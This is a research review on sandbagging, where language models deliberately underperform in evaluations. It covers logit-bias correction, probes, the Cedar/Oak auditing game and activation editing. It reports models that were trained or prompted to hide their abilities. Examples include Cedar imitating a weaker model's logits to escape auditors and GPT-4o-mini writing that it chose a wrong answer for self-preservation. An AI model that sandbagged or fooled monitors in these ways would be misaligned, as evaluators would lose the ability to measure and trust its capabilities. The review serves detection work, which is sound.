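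In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli then tried six instructions on two Llama models. When told simply to underperform, the models chose a single letter for 50% and 64% of their answers, but they were still more likely to be right on questions they had answered correctly when answering honestly. That connection disappeared when they were told to identify the most likely correct answer and then avoid it. One model answered I on 99.9% of the questions and the other on 87.4%, and both also answered I whenever the prompt specified the answer format but contained no question. This instruction described sandbagging more exactly than the others, but it produced the least informative answers, with accuracy at or near chance. Cacioli suggests that identifying the correct answer and then avoiding it may be too much for models of this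 size.

### Stronger models below the floor

Much larger models can do what these small ones could not. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability. Neither followed the requested percentages closely. When asked for 60%, Claude scored 98.0% and Gemini 91.6%. Both scored 1.2% (three of 250) when Claude was asked for 20% and Gemini for 30%.

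To interpret such scores, an evaluator needs to know how badly a model could do without using the questions at all. Suppose a share p_c of the correct answers are at letter c, and the model gives that letter for a share q_c of its answers. If its choices don't depend on what is correct, its expected accuracy is

E[accuracy] = Σ_c p_c q_c.

This is a weighted average of the p_c values, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The rarest correct letter in this test was D, at 23.7%, so even a model that always answered D would be expected to score about that much. A score of 1.2% is possible only if the answers depend on which option is correct. Claude's 22.4% at the 40% request is only half a standard deviation below 23.7%, so it could easily be chance.

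A below-floor score is strong evidence, but a model can avoid one by getting a few more questions right. It can also underperform without favouring a letter. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer like a beginner student, its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, which is above the floor, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters.

### A lower score from a nearly constant shift

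Gan and colleagues also trained a model to reach chosen scores. They fitted Qwen3.5-4B with an adapter, a small set of added weights, trained on a weaker Qwen model's answers. By scaling the adapter up or down, they could lower accuracy on four-option questions from about 90% to 24%. They then tested the model on questions they had not used to set the scale. For the two targets within the method's reliable range, its scores were off by 1.9 percentage points on average.

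At its strongest setting, the resulting model answered D in 97% of its errors on questions the original model had answered correctly. The weaker Qwen model had spread its answers almost evenly, so the trained model can't have copied the preference for D from it. Two Llama models trained in the same way concentrated their answers on A instead. When the researchers shuffled the contents of the options but left the letters in place, a moderately weakened version still answered D 66.5% of the time.

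The pattern was much less obvious when the score was only slightly lower. At 75% accuracy, about the same as the weaker model's, the trained model answered D 46% of the time, while the weaker model's most frequent letter made up 27–28% of its answers. The trained model also solved 41% of the hardest third of questions, compared with 15% for the weaker model, but missed more of the easy ones. An evaluator could therefore check the difficulty of the questions a model misses as well as the letters it chooses, since a model that can solve many hard questions should not fail so many easy ones.

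Reading individual replies was less useful. Two people sorted 740 transcripts by type of error, and on the reasoning questions the trained model and the weaker one made almost the same mix of errors.

Most of the accuracy loss came from a shift in the logits toward D. With the adapter at half strength, D's logit rose by an average of 1.14, while those of A, B and C fell by 0.22, 0.39 and 0.18. The shift mostly changed answers where the original model's top two logits were close. The average gap between them was 1.07 where the answer changed and 4.99 where it stayed the same.

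Gan and colleagues then estimated the average shift on half of the questions and subtracted it from the logits on the other half. At a stronger setting, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, and D's share of the answers fell from 70% to 13%. They report recovering 52% of the lost accuracy, but their rounded accuracies, including the original score of 89.4%, give about 56%. For a model trained by a related method, the recovery was 59%.

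### Why the ranking survives

If the shift is the same for every question, the new logit of letter i on question q is

z′_i(q) = z_i(q) + b_i,

where b_i depends on the letter but not on the question. The margin between two letters then changes by b_i − b_j every time. Suppose the correct answer to one question is B, with a logit of 9, and D has a logit of 8. The average shifts above turn these into 8.61 and 9.14, so the model prints D. If D had started at 4, B would still win comfortably. In both cases the model's preference for B over D has fallen by 1.53. As with a shifted YES–NO margin, the AUC is therefore unchanged, and subtracting the constants restores the original choices.

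Subtracting one fixed number per answer letter recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but not all of it, presumably because the real shift was not perfectly constant. The four numbers came from other questions, so they couldn't have supplied the missing answers. The recovery is therefore strong evidence that the trained model was still computing much of what it needed to answer correctly.

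Gan and colleagues found the shift by comparing the model's logits with the adapter on and off. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging won't normally have an unaltered copy, but could estimate the shift by fitting one constant per letter on questions with known answers. Without an answer key, the evaluator can still remove the bias by asking each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and averaging each option's log-probability. Every average then includes the same bias, (b_A + b_B + b_C + b_D)/4, which cancels when the options are compared.

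An honest but miscalibrated model can have exactly the same pattern of logits as a model made to underperform, as Qwen3-0.6B did when it answered YES to every logic question. Qwen3-0.6B's logits were already off from the correct threshold, while Gan and colleagues' adapter moved its model's logits away from it. Recovering the answers shows that both models had usable information, but it doesn't show how the shift arose.

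Whether an honest model favors one answer can also depend on the test's format. Gan and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to six ordinary Qwen models at two sampling settings, and none chose any letter for more than 30% of its answers. The six included Qwen3-0.6B, which always said YES in another test. Letter counts, like readout gaps, therefore need a comparison with harmless questions in the same format.

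### When there is no letter to favour

The constant shift depends on having a few fixed answers. Gan and colleagues also tested tool use, where the model had to write a function call with the right name and arguments. No single token makes most calls wrong, and the weakened Qwen model failed much as a genuinely weaker one would. Among calls that the original model got right, the distributions of error types in these two models differed by only 0.09, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The weakened model's difficulty profile also matched the weaker model's more closely than it had on multiple choice.

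This result comes from one family of models. The researchers tried to repeat it with Llama, but the weaker Llama model got only 5.4% of the calls right, so its errors were a poor standard for comparison. The most realistic tests of dangerous abilities have models write programs, plan experiments or use tools, where it's unclear what an evaluator would subtract from the logits. A multiple-choice version of such a test might reveal a shifted threshold, but only for the part of the skill that multiple choice can measure.

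### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

If a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can also compare the answer it reaches there with the answer it submits. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, produced many cases where the two differed. The models read documentation before answering questions. One version included a threat to remove their abilities if they scored well, which a second AI model rewrote repeatedly to make it more effective. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 97.8% with harmless documentation to 4.0% with the most effective threat.

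In one example, GPT-4o-mini calculated that 385 + 898 = 1283, identified this as option D, and then wrote that it had to choose a wrong answer for self-preservation. It submitted option A, 1265. An evaluator could get the correct answer from this reply without using logits or a probe.

Chaudhary also replaced the reasoning in 2,419 wrong replies with reasoning the same model had written under the harmless documentation. In 99.3% of cases, the original reasoning had shown signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the right answer. Chaudhary takes this as evidence that the written reasoning caused the wrong answers. But the replacement text would usually have stated the correct option, so the model only had to copy it. The experiment shows that the submitted answer follows the preceding reasoning, but it shows much less about why the model wrote that reasoning.

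It is also uncertain whether the models were protecting themselves. One of the rewritten files contained an instruction in capital letters not to exceed 10% accuracy, and a model might simply have obeyed it. Chaudhary replies that a simple warning about scoring above 50% had almost no effect, but that warning described a consequence and contained no instruction.

Some models stated a plan to underperform and then submitted the right answer. In one reply to a knowledge question, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would choose B, $25,300, but submitted the correct answer, $23,000. Chaudhary reports this mismatch in 4–8% of arithmetic questions, 24–42% of mathematical word problems and 42–78% of science and technology exam questions, counting only questions the model could answer under the harmless documentation.

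The highest figures probably exaggerate how often models intended to fail. Chaudhary's classifier counted a reply as showing intent if it showed strategic behaviour or awareness of the evaluation. GPT-4o-mini answered about 491 of 600 exam questions correctly under the harmless documentation, and the classifier found intent in 489 of its replies to those questions under the threat. With nearly every reply flagged, the 78% is little more than the share of questions the model still got right. Some of the flagged replies may have mentioned the threat without showing a plan to answer incorrectly.

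#### The same disagreement without a motive

Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer can also be an ordinary error. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) tested models on logic problems with operators such as "BLIF" and "TARN", which the prompt defined with a truth table. On problems with seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in 450 attempts. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last step gave True, but the model answered False.

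When the researchers showed these solutions to Claude in new conversations and asked for the value computed in the last step, it gave the right value all 31 times. On a second set of problems, it made 34 errors in 300 attempts, and telling it to look up each step in the table eliminated all 34. In both sets, every error was an answer of False when the correct answer was True. This resembles the bias towards one answer word seen in miscalibrated models, although Rao and colleagues did not measure the logits.

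A disagreement between reasoning and answer, like a gap between a probe and the text, can therefore show that the model had the answer without showing why it gave another. Written reasoning sometimes includes a motive as well, as in Chaudhary's arithmetic example. A stronger test is to change the supposed motive and keep the questions the same. A general fault in copying answers can't explain the fall from 97.8% to 4.0% when only the documentation changed.

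Models may also reveal the correct answer when asked to justify a wrong one. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to write the reasoning of a student who had reached a particular wrong answer. In a recurring failure, models solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step, such as deriving 18 and changing it to 36. An evaluator could look for such sudden changes. They won't always appear, since in other experiments frontier models have fabricated reasoning well enough to get past monitors.

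### What log-probabilities can establish

An evaluator who has a model's log-probabilities but not its activations can set a lower bound on how well the model can distinguish between answers. If correcting a constant bias raises accuracy from 53% to 73% on questions not used to fit the correction, the model had at least enough information about the answers to score 73%. This is stronger evidence than a probe with the same accuracy would provide, because the correction has very few parameters to fit. However, it only shows that the model can choose among listed options, not that it can produce an answer without them.

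The evaluator can also test whether the bias depends on the situation. If D's logit rises by two only when the documentation warns against a high score, a permanent preference for D can't explain the increase. The model might still be following an instruction, reacting to unfamiliar wording or avoiding a subject it was trained to avoid. Log-probabilities can't distinguish these causes from the model's own strategy.

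When a model reasons in writing, its log-probabilities depend on where the evaluator measures them. Once the model has written that it will select A, the log-probabilities at the answer will probably favour A, whatever it calculated earlier. Chaudhary's replacement experiment suggests how strongly the answer depends on the preceding text. Measuring log-probabilities before the reasoning avoids this problem, but misses any ability that the model has only when it can write out its steps.

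A poor result after correction is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Gan and colleagues could estimate the average shift by switching the adapter on and off, but subtracting that estimate left 41–48% of the lost accuracy unrecovered. A model can also learn to give misleading log-probabilities. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the team building the models trained one, Cedar, to imitate a weaker model's logit distributions under certain conditions. The team looking for sandbagging analysed transcripts extensively and tried many prompts without catching Cedar. If the imitation is accurate, correcting the logits will recover only the weaker model's ability, and an evaluator would have to examine the activations or alter the model to find more.

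## Probes on models made to give wrong answers

A model that imitates a weaker model's logits can hide an ability from anyone who reads only its text and log-probabilities. An answer probe directly tests whether the model's activations still contain the withheld answer, but most research on sandbagging has used intent probes instead.

### Models that answer falsely for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with its own mistake. In the addition set, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, so the model should call 12 + 34 = 56 false for Alice and true for Bob. Another set asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts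 a second, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". They trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

The researchers trained their probes only on prompts with Alice. The correct answer and the model's printed answer are the same there, so a probe could learn to predict either one. Prompts with Bob separate the two. To measure which one the probe had learned, Mallen and colleagues calculated

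share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, which appended each possible answer to the prompt in turn and fitted a logistic regression to both sets of activations, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder version, the researchers trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

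The floor was close to chance, and Mallen and colleagues report similar results when they used the model's own output in place of the floor. No single threshold could have corrected these answers. Villuri and colleagues call this pattern concealment, and it appeared here in models that researchers had deliberately trained to give wrong answers.

Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, but some probes on later layers reproduced Bob's mistakes. An evaluator who picked the layer with the best score on honest answers might choose one that fails on dishonest ones. Mallen and colleagues instead used the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over chance was at least 95% of its maximum, measured on the kind of questions it was trained on.

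The right answer was unsurprisingly present for addition, since Bob's rule requires the model to work out the correct sum first. For implication, the model only has to spot a negation to follow Bob's rule. The probe still recovered 86% of the gap in the harder test, so the models apparently kept computing an answer that the rule did not require. The probe recovered only 40% of that gap on science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in an accompanying passage. Of the 12 question sets, this one is the closest to a test of dangerous knowledge.

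A real sandbagger might be harder to probe for other reasons. The fine-tuning that taught these models to err for Bob also taught them to answer the same kinds of question correctly for Alice, which may have made the correct answer easier to find. When the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead of adding a small adapter, the share recovered in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%. The models also didn't have to decide when to underperform, because the prompt contained an explicit cue.

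Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without any examples of false answers. They fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question's outputs fell from the distribution's centre. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. The method did worst on the sets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that it was not simply detecting the name.

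### The missing test on sandbagging models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment on models that sandbag. This is odd, because researchers already have the materials they need: password-locked models, exam questions with answer keys, and well-understood probes. The best evidence that an answer probe can recover a withheld answer therefore still comes from small models with an artificial quirk.

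The most similar recent experiment is in *Telling FIBS*. The researchers collected exam questions that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. They added a hint that could push the model towards another letter, and kept the questions on which it followed the hint only some of the time. After each answer they appended a question, such as whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key. They ran the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores.

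In Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, the best probes distinguished sincere answers from pressured ones almost perfectly, but so did the model's own log-probabilities for "Yes" and "No" after the same question. An evaluator with only log-probabilities might therefore have done as well on these models as one with full access. The activations had a clear advantage only in some models, including a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. The probe also shows only that the printed letter differs from the model's usual answer, so on a question with four options, any of the other three could be the usual answer.

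### A probe trained on pretended dishonesty

The best-known intent probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They told Llama 3.3 70B to act honestly or dishonestly while making simple factual statements, and trained a linear classifier on its activations. They then applied the classifier to quite different situations, including roleplay, concealed insider trading and sandbagging, and reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

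A probe used as a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose one that should flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, and reported that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive roleplay replies, down from 96%. The correction doesn't change the AUCs.

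### From prompted to trained underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried the same kind of probe on sandbagging in a 2025 research update introduced by Bloom and Cooney. In the first experiment, the team told Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a very weak model and gave it mostly multiple-choice questions. They counted an answer as sandbagged only if the model got the question right without the instruction and wrong with it. The deception probe did consistently well, while a second AI model that read Llama's written reasoning did worse as the questions became harder.

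The second experiment used Llama 3.3 70B on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string. The model solved 46% of the challenges normally and 26% when told to do everything badly. Sometimes it submitted the words "Fake flag", but more often it did part of the task, wrote an arbitrary string to a file, then read the file and submitted that string. The AI monitor separated sandbagged runs from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.74, and the probe reached 0.97 or 0.99 depending on whether the team used its average or its highest score in each run. With a threshold taken from ordinary chat, the probe caught 88% of sandbagged runs and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. These are good figures, but only 17 runs counted as sandbagged. The probe also worked less well on simple multiple-choice questions for this model than for the smaller one.

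For the third experiment, the team fine-tuned four models to sandbag, some with passwords and some with triggers that switched the underperformance on, and trained new probes on each. The probes caught significantly fewer cases at a low false-positive rate, although the size of the drop varied between models. The tokens on which they scored highly also made less sense to the researchers. (A fourth part of the update, a search of the Institute's past test runs, found no evidence of sandbagging.)

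#### Is the probe reading the instruction?

A commenter on the update objected that good results on prompted sandbagging may mean very little. Attention carries information from the prompt, which tells the model to underperform, into the activations of every later token. A probe might therefore detect the instruction rather than a decision to answer wrongly. The team had already acknowledged that this gave the probe an advantage over the AI monitor, because they had hidden the prompt from the monitor.

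The team replied that the probe's training data contained no sandbagging instructions. They said it was trained on short true and false statements, and that in live conversations it seemed to respond to something like lying or wrongness. The commenter doubted that the team had enough evidence to be confident of this, and the team conceded that they didn't. The lack of sandbagging instructions in the training data does make it less likely that the probe was simply detecting the wording of the prompt. But the training examples also included an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and an instruction to hide one's abilities could easily produce similar activations.

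Trained models avoid the problem because nothing in the prompt asks them to do badly. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of them from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each had a secret that it acted on and denied. One kind, for example, deliberately got mathematics questions wrong in English but answered normally in other languages. The researchers asked the models about their secrets and compared the false denials with honest answers to similar questions. They kept only the denials in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

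The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
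| Log-probabilities of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A misplaced threshold explains part of the first probe's failure. An AUC of 0.75 allows a best accuracy of about 68% by the normal-curve formulas used earlier for margins, which is well above 52% but well below the 85% on prompted lies. Fine-tuning can't explain all of the remaining loss either, because the first probe's balanced accuracy was still at chance when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model one of the same secrets in its prompt. The second probe scored 0.85 in that test, so fine-tuning probably did cause the second probe's decline.

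An AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had discarded every lie where the reasoning did not reveal the secret.

#### Better probes, and one stubborn sandbagger

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on seven of these models and on one model it introduces. Its probes were trained on far more data, 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation itself showed whether the final reply was false. The best designs also read several layers and many tokens at once. On agents secretly pursuing a task the user had not requested, the strongest probes slightly outperformed AI monitors that read the agents' actions, with an AUC of 0.987 against 0.977 in one set of environments.

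On the models with secrets, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight and above 0.8 for two more. The mathematics sandbagger scored 0.63, but its AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of it underperforming. The researchers suggest that without such an example the model may not believe that it sandbags, and so isn't lying when it denies it. If they are right, even a perfect lie detector might miss a sandbagger that is asked about its behaviour before a test.

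Log-probabilities again did about as well as the probe on activations. The median AUC across the eight models was 0.913 for the log-probabilities of the model's own reply to the follow-up question and 0.908 for the probe.

### The auditing game

These experiments used detectors on models whose behaviour the researchers already knew. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, the auditors did not know which models were sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks. The auditors, a blue team of similar size, estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tasks. A referee enforced the rules.

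A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given a password. A benign model had to score within five points of the model it came from. The red team could not train any model directly against probes, but it could add unusual behaviors that might make the probes less accurate. To win outright, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and support this with evidence the referee could follow.

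In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The last two columns show the team's overall estimated probability of sandbagging after each phase.

| Model | What the red team had made | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives and repeated the answer options | 92% | 92% |
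| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks by imitating Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes changed language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on capture-the-flag challenges with tools; had Baobab's habits | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in five after the first phase and two in five after the second. Its first report concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team clearly suspected the wrong models, though its probabilities may be somewhat exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident verdicts.

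#### What the text suggested

The red team made Cedar and Oak by training Llama 3.3 70B to copy the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. It noticed that Oak kept failing to use its tools properly, but Llama 3.1 8B, the team's trusted comparison model, sometimes failed in similar ways.

The benign models looked more suspicious. Baobab scored 49.9% on difficult science questions, and an AI agent reading its transcripts suggested that a score so close to 50% might be deliberate. Yew seemed suspicious because it repeated commands that had already failed. Its extra layers also made it look bigger than it was, so the blue team expected it to perform better.

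The team also tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses that nobody expected to help, to see whether any would bring out hidden ability. Some irrelevant prompts improved benign models as much as serious ones did, and Cedar improved less than Yew. But an eight-point gain on the capture-the-flag challenges led the team to suspect Oak, which was the only correct accusation of the first phase.

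The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game. The benign models had no odd habits, and the blue team accused none of them. It caught one of the two sandbaggers from its transcripts, in which some errors were obviously intentional. The red team had trained that model on outputs generated under an instruction to underperform.

#### What the probes found

The deception probes would have improved the blue team's verdicts if the team had trusted them. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tasks, at both a middle layer and the last layer, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar had its password, and that they were higher than the original Llama model's. The difference remained after they controlled for whether each answer was correct, so the probe was not just detecting wrong answers.

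The probe failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The blue team was not misled, because it had tested every probe by telling the model to sandbag and checking that the score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so the team set that probe aside. The odd habits of Baobab and Oak caused false alarms, which the team noticed but had no clean way to remove. Maple's scores looked high against a small set of ordinary conversations, but the team found only afterwards that they were not high against a larger set.

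After the game, the researchers trained a more specific probe on transcripts in which Llama 3.1 8B followed instructions to sandbag. It gave Cedar higher scores on some tasks but missed its sandbagging on a set of reasoning puzzles, and it failed completely on Oak. The researchers also examined features found by sparse autoencoders. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak concerned errors and hedging. But in the unmodified Llama model, the strongest feature during the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, and an auditor might easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

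#### What training found

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned four of the five models, each time on a single correct solution to one problem, and measured how much the model's score rose on the rest of the task. It had no time to train Yew, so its estimate for that model did not change. Cedar improved greatly, especially on the tasks where it was sandbagging most. Training it on a solution to one science question raised its score on the capture-the-flag challenges by 17 points. Because of these gains, the blue team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%.

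The same method misled the team about Oak. The team ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag solutions, so it trained on two other tasks instead. When this didn't improve Oak's capture-the-flag score, the team lowered its estimate to 49%. The researchers later found that training on capture-the-flag solutions would have raised the score by about 35 points. The password raises it by only 13, so the gain from training would have greatly overstated how much Oak was holding back.

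Some benign models improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the team still suspected it, and Llama 3.1 8B gained ten on reasoning puzzles. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves from the example. The team also kept the stage of training with the highest test score, which would tend to exaggerate every model's gains. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had worked on sandbaggers in earlier research but improved none of the models the team tried it on.

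Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who trains every model on a few good solutions doesn't need to know which models were sandbagging.

#### Asking the sandbaggers

Cooney and colleagues later asked Cedar and Oak directly whether they had been trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. Both answered yes, but so did the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, which had received no such training.

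*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to make such confessions more informative. The researchers trained an adapter that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, then added it to the sandbagging models from the game. These models reported some form of sandbagging more often than any of the non-sandbagging models tested, though they did not describe their behaviour correctly. Such reports would be a useful warning, but unlike the blue team's test, this one was not blind.

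### How a detector can learn the wrong difference

A sandbagging model usually differs from an honest one in many ways besides honesty. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a piece of text. The sandbagging detector caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed replies from several models, but 2% when the honest and sandbagged replies came from the same model. It could also separate one model's honest replies from another's, because it had learned to recognise the models.

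These detectors used only the text, but a probe on activations could make a similar mistake. Maple's raised scores show that even a benign model can differ from a baseline. The best control compares a model with itself. Cedar's scores passed that test and Oak's failed it, but Taylor and colleagues needed the models' passwords to run it, which an evaluator of an unknown model won't have.

Lin and colleagues found a related fault in AI monitors, which tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious (correlation −0.66). Such a monitor will flag any weak model as sandbagging. They had more success checking whether a model's answers stayed consistent across contexts, which caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate.

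#### Intentions stated in the text

A probe can also succeed because the model has written down what it plans to do. In the exam experiment in *Telling FIBS*, leaving the model's reasoning in the conversation raised every AUC for the two model families tested this way. The researchers removed the reasoning for their main results. They also compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal in the same words, when one was lying and the other was telling the truth. The identical text could not be used to tell the models apart, but the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995.

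That comparison uses two different models, so a probe could succeed on it just by detecting which model gave the answer. The main tests on hidden goals avoid this problem because they compare each model's false denials with its own honest denials. Together, the two designs rule out most of the obvious shortcuts.

#### Rankings that reverse

An independent researcher used responses released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to train probes on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes had average AUCs of about 0.9 when tested on the same kind of deception they were trained on, but averaged 0.47 when tested on a different kind. In all five models, probes trained on roleplay tended to score sandbagging replies as less deceptive than honest ones, with AUCs from 0.16 to 0.27.

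Reversing the scores would have repaired the ranking, but an evaluator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that. It is also unclear how much the result shows about detecting deception. The small models were processing replies that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so they were not themselves underperforming. In the sandbagging data, nearly all the deceptive answers were to questions about dangerous knowledge, while most of the honest ones were to general exam questions. Classifying answers only by which set the question came from gave an AUC of 0.946. A probe trained and tested on such data could therefore score almost perfectly by detecting the question's subject.

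The probe's AUC also depends on which tokens' activations are averaged. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, averaging over the whole reply gave an AUC of 0.22, and averaging over the last four tokens gave 0.58. When the researcher replaced each reply with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer, the whole-reply AUC rose to 0.43 and the last-four-token AUC fell to 0.39. All these tests used one set of responses, but they are a good reason to fix the choice of tokens before looking at the results.

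#### Lies that may not be lies

Errors in the answer key can affect intent probes too. One common test gives a model multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and counts the model as lying if it answers correctly in a harmless setting but incorrectly when the question sounds harmful. Cooney and colleagues used an AI model to check WMDP, the benchmark behind this test, and estimated that roughly a third of its questions may have faulty answer keys. Among published responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the checker disagreed with the key for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers, and an answer probe trained on the same key would learn its errors.

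Cooney and colleagues suspect that most password-locked models underperform automatically, without believing that they are doing so. When a deception probe fails on such a model, it may have missed deception, or there may have been none to detect. Cedar is a partial counterexample, because it was trained with password-locking and the probes still worked.

### Using an intent probe with a readout gap

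An intent probe can help rule out a bias towards one word or letter, which is one harmless cause of a readout gap. If the probe's score rises on dangerous questions but not on harmless ones of the same difficulty and format, a fixed bias is a poor explanation for the gap.

Even a mediocre probe could help. In the invented case where a gap has put 67 models under suspicion, 18 are concealing something and 49 are not. An intent probe that flagged half of the concealing models and a fifth of the others would have a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the same as the better of the two probes on Cooney and colleagues' trained models. It would flag 9 concealing models and about 10 of the others, so the probability that a flagged model was concealing something would rise from 27% to 48%. But it would miss the other 9 concealing models, so an evaluator could not use a low score to clear a model. The calculation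 assumes that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to those of the test that found the gap. That may be optimistic for models like Baobab, whose tendency to repeat the answer options could disturb both tests.

An intent probe cannot replace the answer probe because it does not recover answers. A higher intent-probe score also does not mean that the model is hiding more ability. In tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception in games where Cedar played correctly than in games where it blundered.

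## Restoring the withheld answer by intervention

A probe may find an answer that the model never uses, or one that the probe learned from its training labels. Changing the model avoids both problems. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test, and after an evaluator makes one fixed change to it, it scores 90% on questions that weren't used to choose the change. The change is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers. The model must already have been able to work them out, and something must have stopped it from giving them.

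Fitting a threshold, which repaired the model that always answered YES, is a very simple change of this kind. The training that exposed Cedar in the auditing game is a larger one. Editing the activations leaves the weights unchanged and can also show roughly where in the network the suppression happens.

### Resetting one coordinate

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used four methods to make three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform. They told a model to answer wrongly, fine-tuned it to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a password, or used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers whenever the prompt announced an evaluation. The fourth, circuit breaking, retrained a password-locked model so that, without the password, the activations in its middle layers pointed away from their original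 values.

The researchers could run each model on the same question in an honest condition and a locked one. They did this for 40 school science questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer ℓ, they subtracted the average locked activations from the average honest ones and scaled the result to length one:

v_ℓ = (honest mean − locked mean) / ‖honest mean − locked mean‖.

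They call v the sandbagging axis. The position of an activation vector h along it is a single number, h · v. If t is the position of the honest mean, the edit is

h → h + (t − h · v) v.

For example, if t is 10 and the locked model is at −4 on some question, the edit adds 14 times v. If the model is at −6 on the next question, the edit adds 16 times v. Either way the model ends up at 10, whichever letter is correct, and its activations in all other directions stay the same. Tan and colleagues measured the result as

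recovery = (edited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy).

The Qwen model told to answer wrongly scored 96% in the honest condition and 2% in the locked one. Editing one layer recovered 90% of the difference, so the edited model scored about 87%.

The table shows the number of runs in which editing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap. The researchers chose the layer using separate questions, then used the same axis and layer on a second set of science questions.

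| How the model came to underperform | Runs | Successes, first set | Successes, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Password lock | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 | 13 | 12 |
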